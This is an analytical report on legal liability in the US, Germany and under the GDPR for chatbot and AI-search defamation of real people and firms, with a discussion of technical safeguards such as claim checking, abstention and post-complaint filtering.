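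Knowing that a model sometimes invents things is probably not enough to show actual malice. Suppose a company knows that 1% of its model's statements about people are false. Any one statement is 99% likely to be true, so the company has no reason to doubt it in particular. But if a man proves to the company that he has never faced a murder charge, and the model keeps calling him a murderer, the company has a strong reason to doubt that statement. Henderson and colleagues report that courts applying the actual malice standard have generally required this kind of knowledge about a particular claim, or deliberate blindness to whether it is true. It is unsettled whether a general risk of false statements is enough for negligence.

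The difference matters most when the claimant has already complained. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that someone has a conviction for fraud:

| Person accused | Earlier complaint about the same claim | Fault to prove | Chance of proving fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist unknown outside her town | None | Negligence | Uncertain, and depends on the provider's precautions |
| The same dentist | Yes, but the provider did nothing | Negligence | Good |
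| US senator | None | Actual malice | Very poor |
| The same senator | Yes, but the provider did nothing | Actual malice | Reasonable, if the complaint reached the people responsible |

### Volokh's case for liability, and the obstacles

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* argues that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the *New York Times*. Newspapers can be liable for libel, so this gives AI companies no special immunity. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, likewise treats defamation as an existing exception to First Amendment protection that applies to AI output.

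The case for liability is strongest after a complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's claim that Google kept publishing falsehoods about him after its executives and lawyers knew about them. Volokh thinks a court might find actual malice if Starbuck can prove this. Google would then be in much the same position as a newspaper that reprints a story after learning that it is false.

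Even if no one had complained to the company, a claimant could argue that it was negligent because it could have designed a safer system. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) concedes that this could be costly, because judges and juries would have to evaluate complicated technical claims about which designs were feasible, but notes that the law already accepts this difficulty in cases about cars, pharmaceuticals and surgery.

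Henderson and colleagues are more doubtful that existing law will hold companies liable. They think a model's design is unlikely to amount to reckless disregard for the truth, let alone knowledge that a particular statement is false. A user who believed the answer and repeated it may also lack the necessary fault, so the person falsely accused may have nobody to sue successfully.

Henderson and colleagues also worry about how companies would respond to liability. If complaints give a company the knowledge that makes it liable, it has a reason not to look for them. If every mistake created liability, developers might build models that only praise people or refuse to discuss them, which could hide true information about a sexual predator. They would therefore drop the state-of-mind requirement and make a company liable only if it had not designed its system using standard practices for reducing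 false statements.

Despite these differences, Henderson and colleagues also accept that a company may be liable under existing law if it knows its model regularly produces a particular falsehood and does nothing to stop it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host known for supporting gun rights, brought what appears to be the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output. A journalist had used ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in an unrelated lawsuit. Walters's brief, filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), describes the false summary, which stated that Alan Gottlieb was suing Walters for embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group.

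OpenAI first asked the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia to dismiss the case. The court refused in January 2024 in a short order that gives no reasons, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. After the two sides gathered evidence, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial that a court can give when there is no real dispute about the important facts. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025.

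Cason found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT's output and terms had repeatedly warned the journalist about errors, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that he admitted he had not believed the accusation.

She also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters, whom she treated as a public figure, argued that OpenAI showed actual malice by marketing ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could invent things. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's law firm in the case, says the court also rejected negligence because OpenAI had tried to reduce such errors and warn users about them. The firm says the court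 also found that Walters could not recover any damages.

Walters lost on several grounds, so the case does not show that a warning alone is enough to avoid liability. The facts were also unusually good for OpenAI, since the one known reader was a journalist who doubted the answer. Courts in other states do not have to follow the decision.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above its search results. The first German case about them to attract wide attention involved a publishing house and its subsidiary. The judgment, LG München I (2026), dates from 28 May 2026, but news of it spread in June.

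When someone typed the name of the publishing house's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting summary began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It then listed supposed tricks and gave advice on dealing with them. Google's system had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies, and one of the articles it linked as a source did not mention the publishers.

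The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They then used the form, but on 10 February a search still produced a similar summary. Google asked for more information two weeks later. The summaries eventually changed, and new ones included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

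The Munich Regional Court treated the original summaries as Google's own statements. The summaries had their own wording and structure and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google alone controlled the system, and it could have compared the summaries with their sources.

German law is more lenient towards ordinary search engines. They normally have to act only after someone tells them about an obvious violation, because people need search engines to use the internet and the operators cannot investigate every page. The court found that this reasoning did not apply to AI Overviews. Users can find pages without a summary, and the operator can check its own summary against those pages without contacting anyone. Applying the lenient rule would also leave some victims without a remedy, since they could not sue the websites for claims the websites never made.

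The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google could not avoid the order by changing the summaries, because it had not made a binding promise backed by a penalty and the system might generate the same claims again.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, so the publishers did not need the full proof that a final judgment would require. Google disagreed with the decision, called the errors "specific and narrow", and said it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

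On 1 June, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark dispute over AI Overviews. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the summaries in that case stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source. The legal test was different, but the two rulings suggest that a provider takes on more risk as its summaries move away from their sources.

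### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, after bringing a similar case against Meta, which he later dropped. His complaint alleges that in 2023 Google's Bard chatbot falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He says he complained publicly to Google and then corresponded with an employee, who told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He also says Google's legal department received notices from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

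The suit concerns 22 later outputs, from 14 August to 17 October 2025. They allegedly included invented accusations of sexual assault, a false conviction and a false story that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that these statements are true. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesperson responded to the suit by objecting that a sufficiently creative user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading.

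On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. At that stage, she had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly win. Starbuck had alleged that two people asked him about statements they had seen. He also alleged that Google's own AI had put the number of users who received falsehoods about him at 2,843,917. Adams accepted that the count might be correct.

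Starbuck also relied on an answer in which Google's AI attributed the falsehoods to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called this theory sensational but would not reject it before seeing evidence. Volokh thinks such chatbot "admissions" are not evidence of the facts. His view is more convincing, because a model that can invent a criminal record can also invent a user count or a conspiracy.

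The notices to Google's legal department are a better basis for the claim. Google objected that Starbuck had not set out the notices' contents and that lawyers are not the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams found it possible that the notices identified the same 22 claims and reached people who could have corrected them but did nothing. She also declined to assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the outputs.

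The ruling leaves open whether an AI output can be defamatory, which Google assumed for this motion only. Both sides also agreed, for the same limited purpose, that Starbuck was a public figure. Adams declined to consider Google's warnings because nothing before her established which users had been shown which warning.

### Keene v. Google

The television drama *Black Bird* tells how James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, befriended a suspected serial killer in prison. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google's system may have confused him with the suspected killer.

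In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in northern Illinois, allowed part of the case to continue. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the court treated Keene as a limited public figure (a public figure only for certain matters), so he has to prove actual malice. Google had argued that AI Overviews were starting points for research, not statements of fact, and pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes". The court found that the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared.

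Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He says he first complained to Google on 27 May 2025, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" by its AI. He alleges that an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence on 15 June 2026. If Google did apologise, the apology would be useful evidence that someone there knew about the problem, but Keene would still have to connect that knowledge to the people responsible for AI Overviews.

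The complaint also cites some less drastic statements. One September 2026 summary allegedly called Keene a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and another allegedly said he was sentenced for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. He denies being a kingpin or facing a weapons charge. These claims may be harder to win, because US law generally excuses small inaccuracies if the substance of a statement is true. As of mid-October, Google had not responded to the amended complaint.

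### Why the US rulings can all stand

The rulings in *Starbuck* and *Keene* are consistent with *Walters* because the courts decided different questions on different facts. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, but lost more than a year later, after the court had seen the evidence.

| | *Walters* | *Starbuck* | *Keene* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Summary judgment, after the evidence | Motion to dismiss, before the evidence | Motion to dismiss, before the evidence |
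| Readers | One journalist, who did not believe the answer | Allegedly about 2.8 million users | Allegedly several named people, among others |
| Warnings | Proved | Not yet considered | In dispute |
| What the company knew | No evidence that anyone could have known | Allegedly told several times since 2023 | Allegedly told several times since May 2025 |

The two courts that ruled against Google also apply slightly different tests. Delaware courts require only that success be possible, while federal courts require a claim to be plausible, which Adams places somewhere between possible and probable. Keene has therefore passed a somewhat harder test than Starbuck, but neither has proved anything yet.

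Georgia and Delaware also treat the reader's belief differently. Cason considered whether the journalist believed the accusation. Under Delaware law, Starbuck only has to show that readers would understand a statement's damaging meaning. A Delaware court with the full evidence from *Walters* could still have ruled for OpenAI, because Walters had not proved actual malice.

All three men had to meet the actual malice standard, so these cases are little guide to how an ordinary person's claim would fare. A private claimant may need to prove only negligence, so suits such as solar company Wolf River Electric's against Google could be easier to win. No US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot when Starbuck sued in October 2025, and none were awarded in these three rulings.

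### Whose statement it is, and who was at fault

The Munich court reached a result against Google much faster than the US courts, largely because the publishers wanted an order to stop, and German law does not require fault for such an order. It does generally require fault for damages, so the ruling does not mean Google must compensate everyone whom an AI Overview describes falsely. US courts are reluctant to prohibit speech in advance, so damages are the usual remedy and fault is the central issue.

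The burden of proof also differed. In the United States, the claimant usually has to prove that a statement is false, at least when it concerns a public matter. In Munich, Google had to support with evidence any factual claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. But the publishers had to disprove a milder claim, that they worked with a particular debt collector. They had not, so the court refused to ban it.

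The two systems also differ on free speech. Volokh would protect AI output as fully as a newspaper article. The Munich court gave Google's interest in the summaries less weight because they came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's beliefs. The court's view makes it easier to stop a harmful summary, but a company might also remove a fair but critical summary because it has little to gain from defending one.

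### Warnings and ignored complaints

A warning helps a US provider most if the provider can prove that the particular reader saw it. OpenAI could do this because Walters's case involved one journalist and a known conversation. Proving it is harder for a summary shown to millions of people at the top of a search page, where the notice may change over time or sit behind a menu. Providers therefore need records of what they displayed as well as the warning. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on whether a warning protects a company accused of publishing falsehoods deliberately.

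In Munich, Google argued that users know they should check AI summaries and can follow the links. The court replied that being able to check a statement does not normally excuse it, just as a newspaper can be liable for a false headline that the article inside corrects. The summaries also contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

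Ignoring a complaint is risky in both countries. In the United States, a complaint can give a company specific knowledge of one falsehood, beyond the general knowledge that models make mistakes. The Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own without requiring a complaint, but it also considered whether the duty to check them might begin only after one. Google would have lost under that rule too, because it had received the publishers' complaint and had not compared the summaries with their sources.

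It is less clear how much notice a complaint gives a company. Starbuck first complained about a supposed link to a white supremacist, while his lawsuit concerns later accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. A company that knows about the first falsehood does not necessarily know about the others. But if the model repeats the same accusation in new words, the company can hardly claim it had no warning, so blocking only the sentence in the complaint would be a poor response.

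## Which safeguards reduce false statements about real people and companies?

The most promising safeguard is a second model that checks each claim against the cited pages, as long as it also checks that those pages are about the right person. The system still needs a rule for declining to answer when the sources provide little evidence, and a way to avoid repeating a false claim after someone complains. Few tests have measured false accusations directly, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects, such as health and shopping.

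### Guessing and merging

A language model can always produce another word, whether or not its training data contained the answer. Thousands of pages state a president's birthplace, which makes the right word far more probable than any other. When asked where a plumber was born, the model relies on what people usually write about plumbers, and its answer reads just as fluently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that models would make errors even if their training data contained none. In one of its examples, three popular models tried to give the title of computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

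Models also merge people or companies that appear in similar contexts. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that one of Google's AI Overviews confused him with someone with the same surname and described him as a convicted sex offender. He says he found out after a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts, according to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. Duane Forrester (2026) calls this entity conflation in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. Every fact in such an answer may be true of somebody, but not of the person it names. The false sentence appears in no source, so a filter's index could not have contained it.

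A model may confuse two people even when it has learned the facts about both. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests this with pairs such as the Nobel laureates Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold. Separate questions check whether the model can state the facts about each person, which helps distinguish confusion from missing knowledge.

In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) measured a similar problem in AI agents that compare several items and then describe the one they chose. They ran four open models on shopping and customer-service tasks. Depending on the model and the task, between 0.4% and 54.1% of runs ended with a claim about the chosen item that belonged to another item, echoed the user's request or contradicted the evidence.

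In shopping, most of these errors occurred when the agent presented what the user asked for as a fact about the product. If someone asks for waterproof boots, the agent may describe its choice as waterproof even though the product page never mentions water. Similarly, if someone searches for a company's name plus the word "lawsuit", an agent could say the company has been sued even if no source reports it.

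### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024, its employees found that Google said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it, according to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes the company's complaint against Google.

Google's summary cited four pages. Two of them, the attorney general's April 2022 announcement and a KROC News report, were about a real lawsuit against other solar companies and lenders and did not mention Wolf River. The other two, a customer review and a Minnesota Star Tribune article about hidden fees, did not describe a lawsuit by the attorney general against Wolf River. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that none of the cited pages mentioned the company, but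 the complaint makes that claim about only two of them. The system probably combined pages about Wolf River with pages about the lawsuit.

The accusation against Wolf River varied with the search terms. Google's search box suggested adding phrases such as "lawsuit Minnesota settlement" to the company's name. That search produced a summary that listed Wolf River, which does not lend money, among the solar lenders the attorney general had sued. The summary also mentioned judgments that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. In another search, the accusation was a lawsuit dated March 2024. Some summaries also included advice to complain to the attorney general, and according to PPC Land, several customers did.

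Wolf River says customers left because of these summaries. PPC Land lists cancelled contracts worth $39,680 and $150,000, as well as $174,044 of work for a non-profit, all from March 2025. The customer with the $150,000 contract cancelled even though the chief executive had told them the accusation was false. The company claims it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and has estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The listed contracts are much better evidence than these totals, but they add up to only a small fraction of the claimed losses.

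Google moved the case to a federal court in June 2025. On 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). He did not decide whether the summaries were defamatory. According to the post, the case is considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River does not seem to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of financial loss.

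### Quoting sources instead of summarising them

The strictest safeguard lets the system display only sentences copied from web pages, each with a link. Text-matching software is good at checking whether a quotation appears on the cited page. The sentence about Wolf River would have failed this check because none of the cited pages contained it.

The check would also catch invented attributions. James Keene, who is suing Google over claims that he is a murderer, alleges that an AI Overview cited Wikipedia as the source for his serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny, he says in his complaint that the Wikipedia article didn't state this.

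An accurate quotation can still do harm. It may concern a different person with the same name, repeat a newspaper's own libel, or lose its meaning out of context, as happened with Google's advice on seizures. A system restricted to quotations also can't combine information from several pages, and long quotations may infringe copyright. Providers are unlikely to accept these drawbacks for every question. They could more easily require quotations only for sentences that accuse a named person or company of wrongdoing.

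### Retrieval with citations

Retrieved pages give the model better material than its own guesses, but nothing forces its summary to stick to them, even when it links to them. Researchers measured the result twice in 2026 on Google's AI Overviews:

| | Trending searches | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Sample | 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews | 12,175 cited statements |
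| Unsupported by the cited pages | 11.0% | About 43% |
| Automated checker agreed with people | 98 of 100 verdicts | 81 of 100 verdicts |

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran the test on trending searches. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. The software did not read social media or video pages. If those pages had supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would have been about 5.3%.

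The health figures come from Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*. Besides the unsupported statements, they found that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews had no citations at all for 17.6% of high-risk questions, where a bad answer could do more harm, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

The two results look hard to reconcile, especially since Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 94.8% of the health claims in their sample. Their searches were mostly short, while the other study's health questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation. Xu and colleagues also checked each claim against every page the overview cited and accepted fairly loose support. Their figure is probably closer to the truth for ordinary searches. But two-thirds of their searches concerned sport or entertainment, and summaries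 about little-known people may well be worse.

Better sources would not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim. In the Wolf River case, Google cited the attorney general's own announcement, a highly credible source for a lawsuit by the attorney general.

### Checking each claim with a second model

A provider can check an answer against its cited pages before displaying it. One model splits the answer into single claims and replaces references such as "he" or "the company" with full names. Another model compares each claim with the cited pages and labels it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The system then deletes or rewrites the claims that aren't supported.

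People reviewed 60 claims that Xu and colleagues' checker had marked as unsupported or disputed, and agreed with every label. But the model that extracted claims from the overviews for the checker missed about 17% of the facts, so any accusation among those facts would go unchecked.

Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a small open classifier. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with people, it rejected a statement that people considered supported. A search service that deleted everything HallOumi rejected would lose a lot of good information. Checking also takes extra computing. The health overviews averaged 283 words, and those with citations averaged 8.5 sources. If each source has 2,000 tokens, the checker would read about 17,000 tokens to check an answer of roughly 400.

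A checker that compared names would probably have caught the false claim about Wolf River, because the attorney general's announcement named ten parties and Wolf River was not one of them. If it had only looked for a Minnesota lawsuit over deceptive solar sales, it would have found one and could have missed the error.

Zhu and colleagues built a correction system around this requirement. It reads the model's internal signals just before the model states a fact and estimates the risk that the fact does not belong to the chosen item. If the risk is high, the system searches only the evidence about that item for the right value and corrects the claim. If it finds none, it deletes the claim.

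In the shopping test, correcting selected claims reduced the share of runs with an error from 51.4% to 6.2%. The corrected answers contained 80.7% as many claims as the originals. The real improvement may be smaller, because the researchers judged the corrected answers with the same kind of risk score that had helped to select claims for correction, and checked only some of the results by hand. The method may also work less well for statements about people, who don't have neat lists of attributes as products do.

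Even a perfect checker would show only that a page supports a claim, and the page may be wrong or out of date. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by doctors' criteria.

### Disagreement and abstention

A model that has learned a fact well usually gives the same answer each time. When it guesses, chance picks from many candidates and the answers differ. A system can use this by asking the same question ten times and having another model group the answers by meaning. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the disagreement between them is the entropy

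$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

If the system generates ten answers and each gives a different dissertation title, the entropy is about 3.3 bits, compared with about 0.47 bits if nine of the titles are identical. The system declines to answer when the entropy is above some threshold. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, so the method is easier to justify when an answer might accuse someone than when it gives a recipe.

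Checking whether repeated answers agree catches guesses better than it catches merged identities. Google's summaries about Wolf River gave different dates for the lawsuit but agreed that there was one. The check might have flagged the date, but the claim that the lawsuit existed would probably have passed.

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as with a classifier's threshold. If a wrong answer does $\lambda$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 99% when $\lambda = 99$. Many tests of AI models don't penalize wrong answers, which gives developers a reason to train models to guess.

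Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* sets $\lambda = 1$ for questions in fields such as law, health and business, so the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 67, with 79% of its answers correct and about 12% wrong. The other 9% or so were partial answers or refusals, so it refused at most about 9% of the questions, including any it could have answered.

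Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less than Fable 5.2. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to only 4%, compared with more than half for Fable 5.2. For accusations against real people, this rate matters more than the overall score, because declining to answer damages nobody's reputation. But a model can also achieve a low rate by refusing too often. LFM3-1.7B scored 8%, but it is tiny by current standards and can have learned few of the answers.

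The available results on questions about people are for models from 2024 and 2025. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) gives error rates of 16% for OpenAI's o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Because these models are older and PersonQA asks about public figures, the rates are weak evidence of how current models handle questions about private people.

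### A question about a plumber

Suppose someone asks an AI search service whether Dana Whitlock, a fictional plumber in Millbrook, has been convicted of theft. In this example, she has no criminal record.

A search for Dana Whitlock finds her business page and a newspaper report that "D. Whitlock, 41, a plumber" admitted stealing from customers. The report is about Daniel Whitlock, who lives in another town. The model treats them as the same person and writes that Dana Whitlock admitted theft.

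A claim checker may approve a false claim that the plumber Dana Whitlock admitted theft, because the source report describes another plumber, called D. Whitlock, who did. The checker will reject the claim only if it also compares other details, such as the town. If the report doesn't name the town, the checker should still reject the claim, but the same rule would also reject a true claim based on a report that is about Dana.

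Repeating the question does not help because every answer draws on the same newspaper report. Nine out of ten answers accuse her of theft, so the entropy is only 0.47 bits and the system treats the accusation as reliable.

The safeguards work better if the search finds only her business page. The model's answers would then be guesses, and ten attempts might produce four answers that she has no conviction, three that she was convicted of theft, two of fraud and one of assault. The entropy of these answers is about 1.85 bits, which should be high enough for the system to decline to answer. The claim checker would also reject any accusation, since her business page mentions no crime.

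A model asked ten times whether Whitlock, a plumber, has a criminal conviction might say no every time because most plumbers have none. The answer is correct, but the same reasoning would clear a plumber who did steal. The system should tell the user only that it found no reliable source connecting her with a crime.

### Refusing questions about private people's crimes

A provider could refuse all questions about the crimes of private people. This would protect Dana Whitlock even from the misleading newspaper report. Google already limits its AI Overviews in a similar but much milder way. Xu and colleagues found them on 7.5% of political searches and 9.6% of searches about law and government, compared with 13.7% of searches overall. However, 47.9% of questions beginning with "who" still produced one.

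A system that refuses all questions about alleged wrongdoing would also withhold true information from people with good reasons to ask, such as someone whose plumber has stolen from other customers. A refusal like "I can't discuss her criminal record" suggests that she has one, so the system should give the same reply about everybody. Users may also get around the refusal by rephrasing, as they did when Google's Bard declined to discuss accusations against Peter Henderson.

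Companies could lose business if AI search services become too cautious. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) expects liability to make these services stop naming businesses they might confuse with others. A firm with a common name could then disappear from answers even if it had done nothing wrong.

A better, narrower rule would let the system repeat an accusation only when a reliable source matches the person's full name and at least one other detail, such as a town or an employer. In the example, this would protect Dana Whitlock without hiding Daniel's conviction.

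### Blocking names

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when an answer was about to include certain names. One was David Mayer. OpenAI soon unblocked that name, saying a tool had flagged it by mistake. Another was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose.

A name block is easy to add and reliably stops any sentence that contains the name. But it only matches text, so a false accusation against "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" would get past it. If 500 people share a name, blocking it to protect one of them also stops ChatGPT from writing about the other 499 or finishing a letter that one of them has to sign. Anyone could also disrupt ChatGPT's summary of a web page by adding a blocked name to the page. A name block is therefore reasonable only as an emergency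 measure while the provider prepares something more precise.

### Correcting errors after a complaint

Blocking the false accusation is a better response to a complaint than blocking the person's name. The provider records the false claim and enough detail about the person to distinguish them from namesakes. Whenever an answer mentions that person, a second model checks whether the answer asserts or implies the claim in any wording. Few answers mention someone who has complained, so the check requires little computation overall.

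The check has to cover meaning, because false claims come back in new forms. Google told reporters that it "acted quickly to fix" the errors about Wolf River. But PPC Land reports that on 11 November 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced a summary that mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general. Keene similarly alleges that the false life sentence came back with a new detail, a prison in Butner, North Carolina, so a block on the original wording would not have stopped it.

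The checker also has to distinguish an accusation from a denial, which a similarity score does badly. Otherwise it might block an accurate summary of Wolf River's lawsuit, because the summary has to mention the false claim to explain that it was false.

Some people will complain about accusations that are true. A provider that accepts every complaint will help them hide real convictions, while one that demands too much proof will leave false claims online. A reasonable compromise is to suspend a serious accusation at once if its cited pages do not support it, and to ask the complainant for evidence if they do. This would have helped Wolf River immediately, since anyone could have compared the summary with the four pages. Data-protection law may give individuals a separate right to have such errors corrected.

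After correcting a false claim, the provider should test the correction with many different searches, including the ones its search box suggests. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or updates its search index, because either change can bring the claim back.

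## Do personal data, likeness and trademark law raise the same problem?

Personal data and likeness law raise much the same problem as defamation, because the harmful answer or picture is usually new and no index contains it. Trademark law raises it less, since trademarks are public and a provider can store them in advance. The three conditions for text matching apply to the three fields as follows:

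| Field | Is there a copy to store? | Is the harm in the exact words or pixels? | Does the output settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False personal data | Only after someone reports the error | No, in the meaning | No, it depends on the truth |
| Intimate images | Of pictures already in circulation, not of new ones | No, in what the picture shows | Usually for children, but for adults it depends on consent |
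| Trademarks | Yes, the registers are public | Largely, though similar signs can infringe too | No, it depends on the use and often on what customers would think |

### The European duty to be accurate about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. People can have errors corrected and, in some cases, have data erased. Even a wrong birthday in a private chat can lead to a complaint because the GDPR, unlike defamation law, does not require damage to reputation or anyone else to have seen the error.

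The first complaint by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, concerned a wrong date of birth. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. It said it could block data for prompts such as his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

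The second complaint is more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the story was false but correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children.

The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and notes that Holmen's earlier prompts might have influenced the answer. noyb says other accounts could get the same answer but has published no evidence. The failed attempts are weak evidence against Holmen because ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and noyb says the false story had stopped appearing.

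### Blocking a statement without correcting the model

A model has no entry for Schrems's birthday that an engineer could edit. It computes a date from parameters that it also uses for many other answers. A filter works after this computation, so it can stop a wrong date from appearing without changing the model, but it does not supply the right date. Blocking one wrong day of the year leaves 363 others, and the filter has to recognise the blocked date in every format.

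OpenAI told a complainant that it had no index of its training data by person either. *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), from Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, describes the case, which began in the Netherlands as a request for access to personal data. OpenAI searched for a verified email address, found no match and promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training. That search would miss a page that discusses someone by name without giving their email address. The regulator closed the case as settled, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI's response was enough.

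France's regulator accepts output filtering as a second-best solution. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) describes retraining on corrected data as the most effective remedy, and lets developers handle several requests in one retraining. Developers normally have a month to respond, extendable by two months for complex requests. If retraining would take longer than that or cost too much for the harm at stake, they can filter the outputs instead, provided they show that users cannot get round the filter.

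CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist changes the model's answers about those people, which could reveal who they are. The name blocks that ChatGPT users discovered in 2024 had this weakness.

Retraining is a suitable remedy for a mistake that the model learned from an inaccurate web page. It is less clearly a remedy for Holmen, because the murders were made up and there may be no page to correct. Deleting the pages that do mention him could even lead to more fabrications in the model's output, because it would have less information about him.

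noyb argues that blocking is insufficient because the false information remains inside the system, where the GDPR still applies. That is a good argument about a memorised birthday. It is harder to apply to an invented murder, which may exist only as a tendency to produce such a story after certain prompts. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all, and suggests that this depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented Holmen's story as fact and attached it to real details of his life, so the answer itself would probably qualify.

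By 2026 OpenAI could block information more precisely than it had told Schrems it could. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* reports that the company can now keep specific details about a public figure out of ChatGPT's answers while leaving the rest. It also handles correction requests through web search, which gives the model current public information about the person. Neither method corrects the model's parameters. Web search helps only if it is switched on and somebody has published the correct information, which is unlikely for most private people, so for them the system would have to decline to answer.

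### What the regulators have decided

No European regulator had decided either noyb complaint by late 2026. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the first as pending two years and five months after filing. noyb's case file for Holmen's complaint shows it as pending after 20 months. Ireland's regulator took the lead on it in 2025 because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over the launch of ChatGPT. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists violations concerning the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks, but none concerning false statements about people. On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the fine, which was Europe's only final GDPR decision on the launch of generative AI.

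The court held that Italy lost the power to act once OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Establish, Then Escape?* objects that the violations took place before that establishment existed, so Ireland may have no power over them either. If that is right, a company could escape penalties for its launch period by opening a European office before the regulators finish their work.

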